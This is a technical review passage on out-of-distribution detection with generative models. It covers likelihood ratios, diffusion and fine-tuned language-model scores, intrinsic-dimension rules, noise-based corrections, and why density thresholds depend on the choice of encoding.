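*Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (Zhang and Wischik, 2022) lists several detectors that amount to likelihood ratios with different comparison models. One, by Schirrmeister and colleagues, uses a model trained on a broad collection of images. Another uses a model limited to a small neighbourhood of each pixel, so the ratio removes the part of the likelihood explained by local texture.

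Let H(x) be the entropy of a classifier's class probabilities, which is high when they are nearly equal. Rejecting inputs with high entropy is also a likelihood ratio test, with a comparison density proportional to e^(H(x)) p(x). Under this density, new inputs resemble the training data, except that inputs the classifier is unsure about are more common. Zhang and Wischik knew of no work on what such a distribution would look like.

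Bomatter and colleagues describe a version that makes a new comparison model for every test input by fine-tuning the generative model on that input, then measures how much the input's likelihood improves. They note that separate background models can be hard to construct and add computation. Fine-tuning avoids the difficulty of constructing a background model, but adds training steps to every decision.

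A ratio can also compare features instead of raw inputs. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features lie from the average for a class, relative to how much the features vary in each direction. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) replaces it with a difference:

relative distance to class k = MD_k − MD₀,

where MD_k is the distance to class k and MD₀ is the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data, ignoring classes. As *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) explains, this second Gaussian is meant to model the background. If the distances are squared, their difference is a log-likelihood ratio between two Gaussians, up to a constant and a factor of −2. The change improved the AUROC on the genomics benchmark by up to 15%.

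Better features also help on genomes. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes a transformer trained first to fill in hidden letters in DNA and then to classify the ten known genera. With the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, its AUROC was 0.775, compared with 0.648 for a convolutional network and 0.755 for Ren and colleagues' ratio. The first stage of training included unlabelled sequences from the tuning set, some of which came from bacteria outside the ten genera.

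A classifier can estimate a likelihood ratio without any density model if it is trained to tell familiar inputs from an equal number of examples of the alternative. If q(x) is the probability that a perfect classifier gives to the alternative, then q(x) / (1 − q(x)) equals the ratio of the two densities. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses this approach to find unfamiliar objects pixel by pixel, with a set of outliers as the alternative.

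Ren and colleagues also tested a classifier of this kind, trained to separate familiar inputs from mutated ones. With perfect networks and the same mutation rate, it would rank inputs exactly as their ratio does. In practice, its AUROC was 0.455 on digits, 0.508 on house numbers and 0.635 on genomes. Ren and colleagues suggest that the features it learned were good for spotting mutations but didn't help it detect other new inputs. The ratio's success on digits therefore depends on how the two generative models behave on images neither has seen, as well as on the choice of alternative.

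### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to predict the noise added to an image. Its average error over all noise levels gives an estimate related to the negative log-likelihood.

Goodier and Campbell (2023), in *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, built a ratio from a single such model. When the noise is faint, the prediction depends mostly on fine detail and is easier for simple images, even unfamiliar ones. When the noise is strong, the network has to rely on the larger shapes it has learned. Their score is

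average error at noise levels up to k − average error at all noise levels,

and a low value marks an image as new. The first term acts as the background model. With invented figures, a shirt might have errors of 0.30 at faint noise and 0.20 overall, for a score of 0.10, and a digit 0.20 and 0.22, for a score of −0.02. The digit has the lower error at faint noise, but loses that advantage at the levels where shape matters.

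Goodier and Campbell trained on FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 and tested on 1,000 familiar and 1,000 new images for each. When the new images were digits, the AUROC rose from 0.784 with the overall error to 1.000 whenever k was at most a third of the noise levels. When the new images were house numbers, it rose from 0.941 to between 0.947 and 0.964, depending on k. Goodier and Campbell chose k by its results on these same pairs of datasets, but the differences were small.

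The high starting AUROC for house numbers is puzzling because they have the lower average error in the paper's plot, so treating a high error as a sign of novelty would normally give an AUROC below 0.5. The paper may have used the score in the opposite direction, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Detectors that compare an image with a diffusion model's reconstruction of it did better on house numbers, with an AUROC of up to 0.992.

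These dataset pairs are also among the easier tests. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) notes that methods good at detecting inputs very different from the training data tend to be worse at detecting similar ones, and vice versa.

### Language models

Developers often take a general language model, the base model, and fine-tune it on text from one field. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, used the base model as the background model. Their score is

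S(x) = p_base(x) / p_fine-tuned(x),

and a high value means that the text is new. A team that already has both models needs no further training.

On text, plain likelihood is biased by length. It is a product of one probability per word or word fragment, so it falls with every additional word, and short texts usually have higher likelihoods than long ones. Suppose the fine-tuned model needs 4 bits per word for a 300-word forum post, or 1,200 bits, and 7 bits per word for an unfamiliar 20-word sentence from a film review, or 140 bits. The sentence then has a far higher likelihood than the post. If the base model needs 1,350 bits for the post and 136 for the sentence, log₂ S is −150 for the post and 4 for the sentence, so S correctly ranks the sentence as less familiar.

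The table gives the AUROC with Llama 2, an openly available model, in its version with 7 billion weights.

| Fine-tuned on | New text | Likelihood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Sentences from film reviews | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Newsgroup posts | Longer film reviews | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| Requests to a voice assistant (SNIPS) | Requests of two other types | 0.912 | 0.993 |
| Requests in 150 categories (CLINC150) | Requests outside them | 0.821 | 0.917 |
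| Emails (Enron) | Spam | 0.721 | 0.991 |
| Emails (SpamAssassin) | Spam | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| Text messages | Spam | 0.960 | 0.866 |

The perfect scores on newsgroup posts are not unique to likelihood ratios. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (2023) reports near-perfect detection of text from other domains using only distances between features in a base model. On the CLINC150 requests, a harder test, a method that used the category labels reached 0.982.

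The ratio made detection worse on text messages. Spammers misspell words to get past filters, so the base model also gives their messages a low probability and the ratio stays low. Zhang and colleagues explain that the method assumes new text is ordinary human language, which these messages aren't. A larger model did even worse, at 0.810.

The ratio can fail on short questions. When Zhang and colleagues tested a model fine-tuned on mathematics with general-knowledge questions from the SQuAD dataset, the ratio for the question alone had an AUROC of 0.214. They then had the fine-tuned model answer each question, because its answers to unfamiliar questions are often unreasonable. For example, it answered a question about power plants with a needless calculation. The ratio for the answer given the question reached 0.739. For a model fine-tuned on law, the same score fell to 0.392, and the ratio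 for the answer alone did best, at 0.908. The best version therefore depends on the model, and choosing it reliably requires some unfamiliar questions to test on.

The idea had worked less well with older models. Earlier researchers who compared GPT-2 with a fine-tuned copy found that the ratio performed worse than another method. Zhang and colleagues attribute their better results to larger models and more training data. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) likewise credits the base model's extensive knowledge of text outside the fine-tuning data.

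### The best test against a named alternative

The theoretical case for ratios is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result of 1933. Suppose familiar inputs have density p_in and new ones have density p_out, and a test may reject only a fixed share of familiar inputs. Among all such tests, the one that rejects inputs with the highest values of

p_out(x) / p_in(x)

detects the largest share of new inputs. Since this holds for every permitted share, the ratio also gives the highest possible AUROC. Unlike a density, it doesn't change with the units of measurement.

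Zhang and Wischik conclude that ratios are the principled way to detect new inputs, not a patch for a failure of likelihood. On their view, a plain likelihood threshold is a ratio with a constant p_out, like the flat density that Smyth chose for the antenna's unknown state. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove that likelihood is optimal if new data are spread uniformly. But nearly all images drawn uniformly look like static, so a likelihood threshold is well suited to rejecting static and much less suited to rejecting house numbers.

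The lemma applies only to the alternative in the formula. Suppose familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If new inputs have standard deviation 2, the ratio grows with distance from zero, so the best test rejects values far from zero and has an AUROC of 0.70. If new inputs have standard deviation 0.5 instead, the ratio is highest at zero, so the best test rejects values near zero. The first test has an AUROC of 0.30 on these inputs, the lowest any test could get on them.

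A background model is thus an assumption about what new inputs look like. These methods use mutated DNA to represent new bacteria, images typical of a compressor to represent new images, and everything in a base model's training data to represent new text. Ren and colleagues say their ratio isolates the distinctive content of an input. Zhang and Wischik find such content hard to define and propose instead to define distinctive features as those that the comparison distribution lacks. *FLatS* (2023) explicitly uses a public text collection, such as Wikipedia, to represent new text.

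No choice of score removes the need for such an assumption. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that, under a mild condition, every score does no better than guessing against some alternatives, even when it uses the exact density of the familiar data. The proof constructs new data that differ from the familiar data but have the same distribution of scores. For example, under a model of a fair die, every roll has likelihood 1/6, including rolls from a loaded die that always lands on three, so a likelihood test can't detect the loaded die from single rolls. A ratio against a die loaded towards six would detect the die loaded towards six, but would treat the threes as familiar. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath therefore argue that comparing ratios makes sense only once researchers have agreed on which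 alternatives matter.

Detection can improve a lot when real examples of the alternative are available. After Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the comparison model on spam, the AUROC for text messages rose from 0.866 to 1.000. On the genomics benchmark, *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports a rise from 0.767 to 0.885 when the detector also trained on a few sequences from each of the 60 test genera. Such examples exist for spam and for sequenced bacteria, but not for the undiscovered bacteria that the benchmark was designed to imitate.

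## Data of low dimension and high density with almost no probability

A likelihood ratio needs a second model for comparison. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, looked for the missing information in the original model instead. They argue that image models never generate simple images, despite assigning them high likelihoods, because these images lie in regions so thin that they hold almost no probability even at very high density. Typical sets depend on the same difference between density and probability, but thin regions can produce it in as few as three dimensions.

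### A sheet and a thread

Kamkari and colleagues illustrate this with a model that mixes two Gaussians whose centres are far apart. The main one stands for the training data. Suppose it has a weight of 0.999 and standard deviations of 1, 1 and 0.0001 in the three directions, which makes it a very thin sheet. The stray one stands for the new data, with a weight of 0.001 and standard deviations of 0.0001, 1 and 0.0001, which makes it a thread. The density at each centre is the weight divided by (2π)^1.5, or 15.75, times the product of the standard deviations:

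main: 0.999 / (15.75 × 1 × 1 × 0.0001) ≈ 634

stray: 0.001 / (15.75 × 0.0001 × 1 × 0.0001) ≈ 6,349.

The thread is ten times as dense at its centre as the sheet, yet only one sample in a thousand comes from the thread. Dividing each component's probability by its central density gives a rough volume, and the thread's volume is 10,000 times smaller than the sheet's. This factor is the wide scale divided by the thin one, and it applies once for each dimension the thread lacks. If the thread lacked ten dimensions instead of one, it could have a probability of 10⁻³⁹ and still be ten times as dense at its centre, but nobody would ever see a sample from it.

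This also explains why the reversal occurs in only one direction. If the new data had more dimensions than the training data, a high density over all those dimensions would add up to a high probability, and the model would generate such images.

The geometry explains why training leaves the extra density in place. If a model misplaces 0.001 of its probability, the average log-likelihood of the training data falls by only 0.001 nats. Kamkari and colleagues rely on a finding by Kirichenko and colleagues to explain why the extra density falls on house numbers in particular, which the geometry leaves open. The finding is that flows learn to predict pixels from their neighbours, which works on many kinds of image.

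*Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2024) gives separate evidence that trained models have such regions. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg searched diffusion models for images of high density and found some with much higher likelihoods than those the usual samplers produce. Many looked like cartoons or blurred pictures, although the training data contained no such images.

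### Local intrinsic dimension

According to the manifold hypothesis, data such as images lie on or near surfaces with far fewer dimensions than the number of input values. *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models* (2025) defines the local intrinsic dimension of a point as the dimension of the surface containing it. This dimension is 1 for a point on a circle drawn in a plane. In the mixture above, it is 2 on the sheet and 1 on the thread.

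The dimension of the data determines how quickly the probability inside a small ball grows with its radius. As long as the ball is wider than the thickness of the surface, doubling the radius multiplies this probability by about 2 to the power of the dimension. In the example, a ball of radius 0.001 contains a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁷ at the centre of the sheet and 8 × 10⁻⁷ at the centre of the thread. At radius 0.01, the probability is 5 × 10⁻⁵ for the sheet and 8 × 10⁻⁶ for the thread. The thread's higher density therefore gives it more probability only in very small balls.

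Older estimators of dimension examine a point's nearest neighbours in the data. They don't work for a new kind of image, because the training set contains no similar images, so Kamkari and colleagues estimate the dimension from the trained model.

A normalizing flow can run backwards and turn noise into an image. The matrix of derivatives of this map describes how small changes to the noise change the image, and its singular values are the factors by which the map stretches those changes in perpendicular directions. An invertible map has no singular values of exactly zero, but many can be close to zero, so the estimated dimension is the number of singular values above a threshold τ. For a flow that produces the sheet, the singular values are 1, 1 and 0.0001, and a τ of 0.01 gives an estimated dimension of 2.

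For a diffusion model, the method makes many copies of the image and adds a little noise to each. At each noisy copy, the network estimates the direction in which the log-density rises fastest, which points back towards the surface at a right angle. Around a sheet in three dimensions, all these directions lie along one line, so the estimated dimension is 3 − 1 = 2. In general, the estimate is the number of input values minus the number of independent directions, again counted with a threshold.

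No single τ worked well for every dataset. Kamkari and colleagues therefore adjusted τ until the average estimated dimension of 80 training images matched the average from local principal component analysis (local PCA), which counts the directions in which an image's nearest neighbours vary. For a flow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, this gave an AUROC of 0.936, compared with about 0.73 for two fixed values of τ.

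### The rule with two thresholds

The detector accepts an input x only if

log p(x) > t₁ and estimated dimension of x > t₂.

This rule rejects inputs of low likelihood, as Bishop's does. It also rejects inputs of high likelihood and low dimension, because they probably lie in a region with almost no probability. The table compares this rule with one that uses likelihood alone.

| Trained on | New images | Flow, likelihood | Flow, two thresholds | Diffusion, likelihood | Diffusion, two thresholds |
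|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.146 | 0.949 | 0.087 | 0.747 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.521 | 0.562 | 0.528 | 0.560 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

The rule corrects the reversals on digits and house numbers. It helps much less on faces and hardly at all on CIFAR-100, whose photographs probably have about the same dimension as those in CIFAR-10. An energy-based model, which learns a density only up to a constant factor, reached 0.887 on faces, but its designers had built it for detection, sacrificing some sample quality.

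These figures are more favourable than an ordinary AUROC. Many pairs of thresholds give the same rate of false alarms, and Kamkari and colleagues use the pair that detects the most new images in the test data. If one threshold is low enough to accept everything, the rule tests only the other score, so it should never do worse than either score alone. In the four cases where they also report the dimension alone, the combined result equals the better of the two individual results. For example, dimension alone scores 0.936 for house numbers against CIFAR-10. With the datasets swapped, it scores 0.014 and likelihood scores 0.987. A user without examples of new inputs would have to fix both thresholds in advance, and the reported areas don't measure how well that would work.

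Kamkari and colleagues also tested two earlier corrections on their own flow. When they trained it on house numbers and tested it on CIFAR-10, Serrà and colleagues' compression score reached 0.771 and Ren and colleagues' likelihood ratio reached 0.302, both well below plain likelihood. Kamkari and colleagues concluded that such methods help with the well-known reversals but harm detection elsewhere. The evidence about the ratio is weaker, because their version of it also scored only 0.299 when the flow was trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, where Ren and colleagues had reported 0.930.

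### Samples from the model itself

Another experiment used the model's own samples in place of the familiar test images. A flow trained on FashionMNIST gave nearly every MNIST digit a higher likelihood than its own samples, so likelihood alone had an AUROC of 0.000. Using the two thresholds raised this to 0.999. For a flow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, the AUROC rose from 0.014 to 0.950.

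Kamkari and colleagues see this as evidence against Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath's view that a poor fit to the training data causes the reversal, since samples match the model's distribution by construction. But the same experiment shows that the fit is imperfect, because the samples mostly had lower likelihoods than real images of the familiar kind. Under a perfect model, the two sets of likelihoods would have the same distribution. Poor fit may therefore contribute to the reversal on real images, even though it can't explain the result on samples.

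### Disagreement between dimension estimators

Kamkari and colleagues acknowledge that their diffusion-based estimates differ greatly from those of established methods. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) cites diffusion-based estimates for MNIST of 66 dimensions for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9. Two nearest-neighbour methods give estimates of 13 and 15 for the whole dataset, though such methods tend to underestimate high dimensions.

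Estimates from different methods also differ when the true dimension is known. In *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025), eight methods gave estimates between 5.9 and 10.0 for a surface of dimension 5, and between 18.0 and 36.5 for a related surface of dimension 20. Local PCA, which Kamkari and colleagues use to set τ, gave 8.4, 14.6 and 26.2 for surfaces of dimension 5, 10 and 20. All three estimates are too high, but they are in the right order, which is all the detector needs.

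Getting the order right still requires reasonably consistent errors, which are harder to achieve with many input values. *Local Hessian Spectral Filtering for Robust Intrinsic Dimension Estimation* (2026) tested estimators on shapes in three dimensions, and then on the shapes embedded among 784 pixel values. On one shape, the average error of FLIPD, a later diffusion-based estimator, rose from 0.36 to 1.61 dimensions, while that of the paper's own method rose from 0.32 to 0.66. According to *FiGuRO* (2026), simple networks can also underfit complicated surfaces, which pushes diffusion-based estimates upwards. Kamkari and colleagues suspect that inaccurate estimates explain why their diffusion-based detector did worse than some other methods in the experiment with generated samples.

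Kamkari and colleagues' method also applies only to flows and diffusion models. Bomatter and colleagues object that it needs the full matrix of derivatives, which takes too much computation for the continuous flows now in use. Kamkari and colleagues considered energy-based models the most promising extension. *Energy Matching* (2025) has since estimated dimension in such a model by counting the directions in which the log-density has almost no curvature. This works at the data point, where diffusion models don't learn the direction in which the log-density rises fastest.

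### Why reversals are rare in tables

If thin regions cause the reversal, it should be rare in data that fill most of the available dimensions. Kim and colleagues' study of 47 tables provides some evidence for this. They trained a constant-volume flow on half of the normal rows in each table, then tested it on the other half and the anomalies. Its AUROC was below 0.5 on only one table, where it was 0.465 and the best of the other methods reached just 0.632.

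Their definition of a reversal requires each method that beats the flow to lead it by more than a set margin. No table met this definition at margins from 0.3 to 0.6, but none could have, because no method led the flow by more than 0.17 on any table. They still found no reversals when they lowered the margin to 0.002.

The number of dimensions matters because small differences in log-density add up. If each of many independent features gives the new data a slightly higher log-density on average, the total difference grows in proportion to the number of features, while its random variation grows only as the square root of that number. For a standard Gaussian model and new data with half the variance in every feature, the AUROC is 0.39 with one feature, 0.14 with ten and below 0.001 with a hundred.

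Kim and colleagues tested this by reducing images to fewer components before training a flow.

| Trained on | New images | 1,024 components | 256 components | 30 components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.231 | 0.298 | 0.314 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.084 | 0.204 | 0.349 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.121 | 0.275 | 0.471 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.993 | 0.914 | 0.862 |

Using fewer components brings every result closer to 0.5, as the argument predicts, but the reversals remain even with 30 components. High dimension therefore amplifies a reversal but is not its only cause. The table with the most features in the study, 1,555, had an AUROC of 0.875.

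Kim and colleagues also compared how strongly input values are correlated in tables and images. They estimated each dataset's intrinsic dimension from nearest neighbours, then divided it by the number of input values. Strong correlation makes this ratio small.

| Dataset | Input values | Estimated dimension | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 15 | 0.019 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 11 | 0.004 |
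| SVHN | 3,072 | 7 | 0.002 |
| magicgamma (table) | 10 | 7 | 0.70 |
| satellite (table) | 36 | 15 | 0.42 |
| waveform (table) | 21 | 17 | 0.81 |

These figures fit the geometric account in two ways. House numbers have a lower estimated dimension than CIFAR-10 images. And in a table whose normal rows fill 7 of 10 dimensions, anomalies can't have many fewer dimensions than the normal rows, so a thin region can't gain nearly as much density as it can in an image. This support is indirect because Kim and colleagues compared whole datasets and didn't estimate the dimension of the anomalies. They also found a ratio below 0.5 in 82% of the 28 tables on which the flow ranked third or lower, but this is hard to interpret without the same figure for the other 19. They left out raw genomic data, which would be a harder test because it has tens of thousands of strongly correlated features.

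### Adding noise to unfamiliar images

Two of the same researchers explain the reversal by entropy instead of dimension. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, start from Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's formula, in which low entropy raises the average likelihood. Adding noise to the new images raises their entropy and should therefore lower their likelihood. If the noise has standard deviation σ in each of d dimensions, the average log-likelihood of familiar data exceeds that of the noisy new data by at least

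(d/2) log(exp(2H_new/d) + 2πeσ²) − H_familiar − KL(familiar ‖ model),

where H is entropy. This lower limit rises with σ. When Kim and Yoon added noise only to house numbers, the AUROC of Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA approached 1 once σ exceeded about 0.01, or two to three brightness levels.

Entropy and dimension are closely related. In the mixture example, the thread has 9.2 nats (the logarithm of 10,000) less entropy than the sheet, and each further missing dimension would remove another 9.2. Noise also affects thin regions most. With σ = 0.001, a point on the thread loses about 100 nats of log-density on average and a point on the sheet about 50, because the thread is thin in two directions and the sheet in one. The thread's original lead was only 2.3 nats. Both accounts therefore predict the effect of noise, so the experiment can't show which is correct.

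Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem assume that the two kinds of data spread over the same space, whereas Kamkari and colleagues find it very plausible that no image belongs to both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem note that their formula doesn't apply directly to models confined to a surface of lower dimension. They cite flows of this type, trained on FashionMNIST, that correctly gave MNIST digits a lower likelihood.

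Kim and Yoon add noise to every image, because new images can't be identified in advance, and they add more noise to images less similar to the training data. A ResNet-152 classifier pretrained on ImageNet turns each image into a list of features. An image's similarity s is its highest cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two feature lists) to any stored training image. The noise has standard deviation 0.4 × (1 − s), so a similarity of 0.95 gives 0.02 and a similarity of 0.80 gives 0.08. A flow then computes the likelihood of the noisy image.

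They also tested a version that discards the image and gives the flow only noise, scaled by the same similarity. The last column uses the similarity alone, without a flow.

| Trained on | New images | Likelihood | Noisy image | Noise only | Similarity alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.026 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.028 | 0.936 | 0.946 | 0.953 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.635 | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
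| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.880 | 0.921 | 0.944 | 0.945 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The method improves greatly on plain likelihood, but the similarity alone does as well or slightly better. Kim and Yoon acknowledge this, and conclude from the noise-only version that a flow's likelihood depends on entropy rather than content. The likelihood of pure noise falls as the noise gets stronger, and the similarity sets the strength of the noise, so a simpler reading is that the flow mostly reproduces the ranking that the classifier's features already supplied.

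To test whether the flow adds anything, they replaced the similarities with random numbers that separated familiar from new images only moderately (AUROC 0.76). The likelihood of the noisy images then had an AUROC between 0.78 and 0.82. But all three tests used a flow trained on house numbers, whose plain likelihood already had an AUROC of at least 0.995 on the same new images. The flow contributed information, but the added noise destroyed much of it.

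## Why a perfect density model would not settle what is anomalous

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argued that a model could still fail to detect anomalies even if it learned the density of its training data exactly. Changing the scale or format in which an object is recorded can change its density, but should not change whether it is anomalous. Most remedies for the high likelihoods that models assign to images of house numbers instead assume that the generative model is at fault or that likelihood needs a correction.

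### The same data on different scales

Suppose a measurement x lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x. Object A has x = 0.2 and density 0.4, while object B has x = 0.9 and density 1.8. A rule that rejects low densities ranks A as more anomalous than B.

Someone else might record the same measurements as y = x⁴. This loses no information, because the fourth root of y gives x back. By the change-of-variables formula, the new density is the old one divided by the factor by which the new scale stretches the neighbourhood of each point, here 4x³:

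density of y = 2x / 4x³ = 1 / (2x²).

The new scale squeezes small values together, so A's density rises to 12.5. B's falls to 0.62, and the rule now treats B as more anomalous. If the scale is x² instead, the stretching factor is 2x, which equals the original density, so every object has density 1 and no object stands out as anomalous under the rule.

The typicality test, which measures how far an input's log-density is from the average, also fails on this last scale. Every log-density is 0, so the average is 0 and every input is perfectly typical.

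| Scale | Density of A | Density of B | A's distance from average log-density | B's distance from average log-density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.40 | 1.80 | 1.11 | 0.39 |
| x⁴ | 12.5 | 0.62 | 2.22 | 0.79 |
| x² | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x², stretched tenfold between 0.7 and 0.9 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 1.84 |
| √(1 − x²) | 1.96 | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.33 |

The fourth scale also reverses the typicality test's ranking. Le Lan and Dinh proved that such scales exist for almost any data. If the densities chosen for the points vary continuously and stay above some positive minimum, an invertible encoding exists that produces exactly those densities, and it needs to change only one of the input values.

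On the last scale, y = √(1 − x²), the density is 2y, the same formula as on the original scale, but A and B have swapped places. Le Lan and Dinh proved the stronger result that, for data with at least two dimensions, an encoding can swap the densities of any two chosen points without changing the overall distribution. This matters for normalizing flows because many different maps produce the same Gaussian noise but place different images near its centre.

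The Gaussian annulus example also depends on the choice of coordinates. If we describe each point of a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions by its direction and its distance r from the centre, the density gains a factor of r^3,071. The density is then zero at the centre, where it was previously highest, and peaks along every direction at a distance of about 55.4. In these coordinates, a density threshold rejects the centre without a typicality test.

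### The invariance principle

Le Lan and Dinh propose that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, re-encoding the data in any continuous, invertible way should not change which inputs a detector flags as anomalous. They compare this with classification, where a photograph of a cat still shows a cat after it is saved in another format, and an ideal classifier for the new format could convert the file back. They accept that a good encoding helps when data are limited, but argue that its influence should disappear when data are unlimited. Density thresholds and typicality tests violate this principle even under these ideal conditions.

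One of their examples is a square image made of 15,625 pixels with randomly drawn colours. About 99.9% are shades of black, 0.1% are white, and 0.01% are a dark grey just outside the range of the blacks. The image looks black with a few white dots, and most people would pick out the dots as anomalous. But the blacks are spread over 1,000 times as much colour space as the whites, so both have a density of about 0.001. The dark grey has a density of 0.0001. A density threshold or a typicality test therefore flags only the grey pixels, which are hard to see.

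The principle covers every invertible encoding, including ones nobody would use, but routine changes of encoding can matter too. Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues (2022), in *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations*, studied simulations of the particle collisions that physicists search for signs of unknown particles. Two of the measurements were the masses of jets, which are sprays of particles. Physicists often replace such masses with their logarithms, which multiplies the density of each collision by the product of its two masses. Kasieczka and colleagues trained a flow on each version and used each flow to select the 1% of collisions with the lowest density. The two selections shared only about 20% of their collisions.

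Changes of coordinates that stretch all points equally, such as subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, keep the ranking of points by density. *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning* (Amram, Letizia and Kuusela, 2026), a review of searches for new particles, lists dependence on the choice of coordinates as a fundamental limitation of outlier detection. An outlier search misses any new particle whose collisions don't fall in the low-density regions of the chosen encoding.

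### Why a ratio keeps its value

A ratio of two densities satisfies the principle because re-encoding divides both densities at a point by the same stretching factor, which cancels. If the second density in the example is 1 everywhere between 0 and 1, the ratios for A and B are 0.4 and 1.8. On the scale x⁴, the second density becomes 31.25 at A and 0.343 at B, and the ratios are still 12.5/31.25 = 0.4 and 0.617/0.343 = 1.8.

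The arbitrary choice is now the second density. If that density is 4x³ instead of the constant, the ratios are 12.5 for A and 0.62 for B on every scale, so B is the more anomalous. These ratios equal the densities at A and B on the scale x⁴. In general, a density threshold on any scale is a ratio test against new inputs spread evenly over that scale, so choosing an encoding for the threshold amounts to choosing a distribution for new inputs. Järve and colleagues suspect that, for any distribution of new inputs, some re-encoding makes them uniform.

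Physicists can sometimes learn the ratio from data instead. Amram and colleagues describe training a classifier to tell apart two unlabelled samples, one of which contains a larger share of the unknown signal. If the signal makes up 10% of one sample and is absent from the other, the ratio of the two samples' densities is

0.9 + 0.1 × (signal density / background density).

This ranks collisions in the same order as the ratio of signal to background. In the tests of Kasieczka and colleagues, its performance was the same in every encoding. But the method needs many examples of the signal in one sample, and both samples must have the same background. Without any signal, the classifier learns random differences between the samples. The method therefore can't judge a single strange input.

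### Detection needs assumptions about the outliers

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath reached a similar conclusion without changing the encoding. They proved that every score fails against some alternatives. In one of their examples, the familiar points have a standard Gaussian distribution in the plane. They make new points by flipping the sign of the second coordinate wherever the two coordinates have opposite signs. The new points all lie in two opposite quarters of the plane, which is obvious in a plot. But flipping a sign doesn't change a point's distance from the centre, so the new points have exactly the same distribution of densities as the old ones, and a density threshold and a typicality test both have an AUROC of 0.5. Multiplying the two coordinates gives a score with an AUROC of 0.75, the highest possible here, but choosing that score requires knowing which pattern to look for.

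Both papers therefore conclude that a detector needs an assumption about which new inputs matter. Amram and colleagues cite a statistical result from 2000 that no test can have power against all alternatives. They recommend several searches with different assumptions.

### Blaming the model

The two papers disagree about why image models fail. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath find it reasonable to assume that the distribution behind CIFAR-10 would never produce an image of a house number, even in infinitely many samples. Under that assumption, the true density of house-number images is zero, and any model that gives them a high density has estimated it badly.

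A model can give impossible items more probability than familiar ones and still generate good samples. In their example, a million familiar items are equally probable, and 10,000 other items are impossible. Suppose a model spreads 1% of the probability evenly over the impossible items. Each then has probability 0.000001, slightly more than the 0.00000099 left for each familiar item. But 99% of the model's samples are still familiar, and its average log-likelihood on familiar items falls by only 0.01 nats. With 100 impossible items, the same reversal lowers it by about 0.0001 nats. Maximum-likelihood training severely penalises a model for giving familiar items almost no probability, but only slightly for putting a little probability elsewhere. With limited data, it therefore favours distributions that are too spread out.

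They also trained a PixelCNN++ to raise the likelihood of clothes and lower that of digits. The AUROC rose from 0.097 to 1.000, while the average log-likelihood of clothes fell only from −1,550 to −1,562, or about 0.02 bits per dimension. The architecture can therefore represent a distribution that ranks the two datasets correctly and fits the clothes almost as well. But the researchers had to include digits in training to find it, which is an assumption about the outliers.

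On this view, typicality tests work because they correct the model's errors. If a model wrongly gives new images unusually high likelihoods, a test that flags unusual likelihoods will catch them. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath reject the explanation that house numbers lie in a region of the true distribution with high density but little probability. They make three arguments against it:

- If the two kinds of image overlap, no method can separate them perfectly.
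- If they overlap, a wrong model can detect new images better than the true one. The researchers treated samples from a trained Glow as the familiar data, so that they knew the true density. For faces, the true density had an AUROC of 0.96, and a partly trained copy had 0.98.
- The typical set is an arbitrary choice. Consider 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time. All heads is about 850 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 heads, yet only the latter is typical. Replacing one typical sequence with all heads gives a set of the same size and slightly higher probability.

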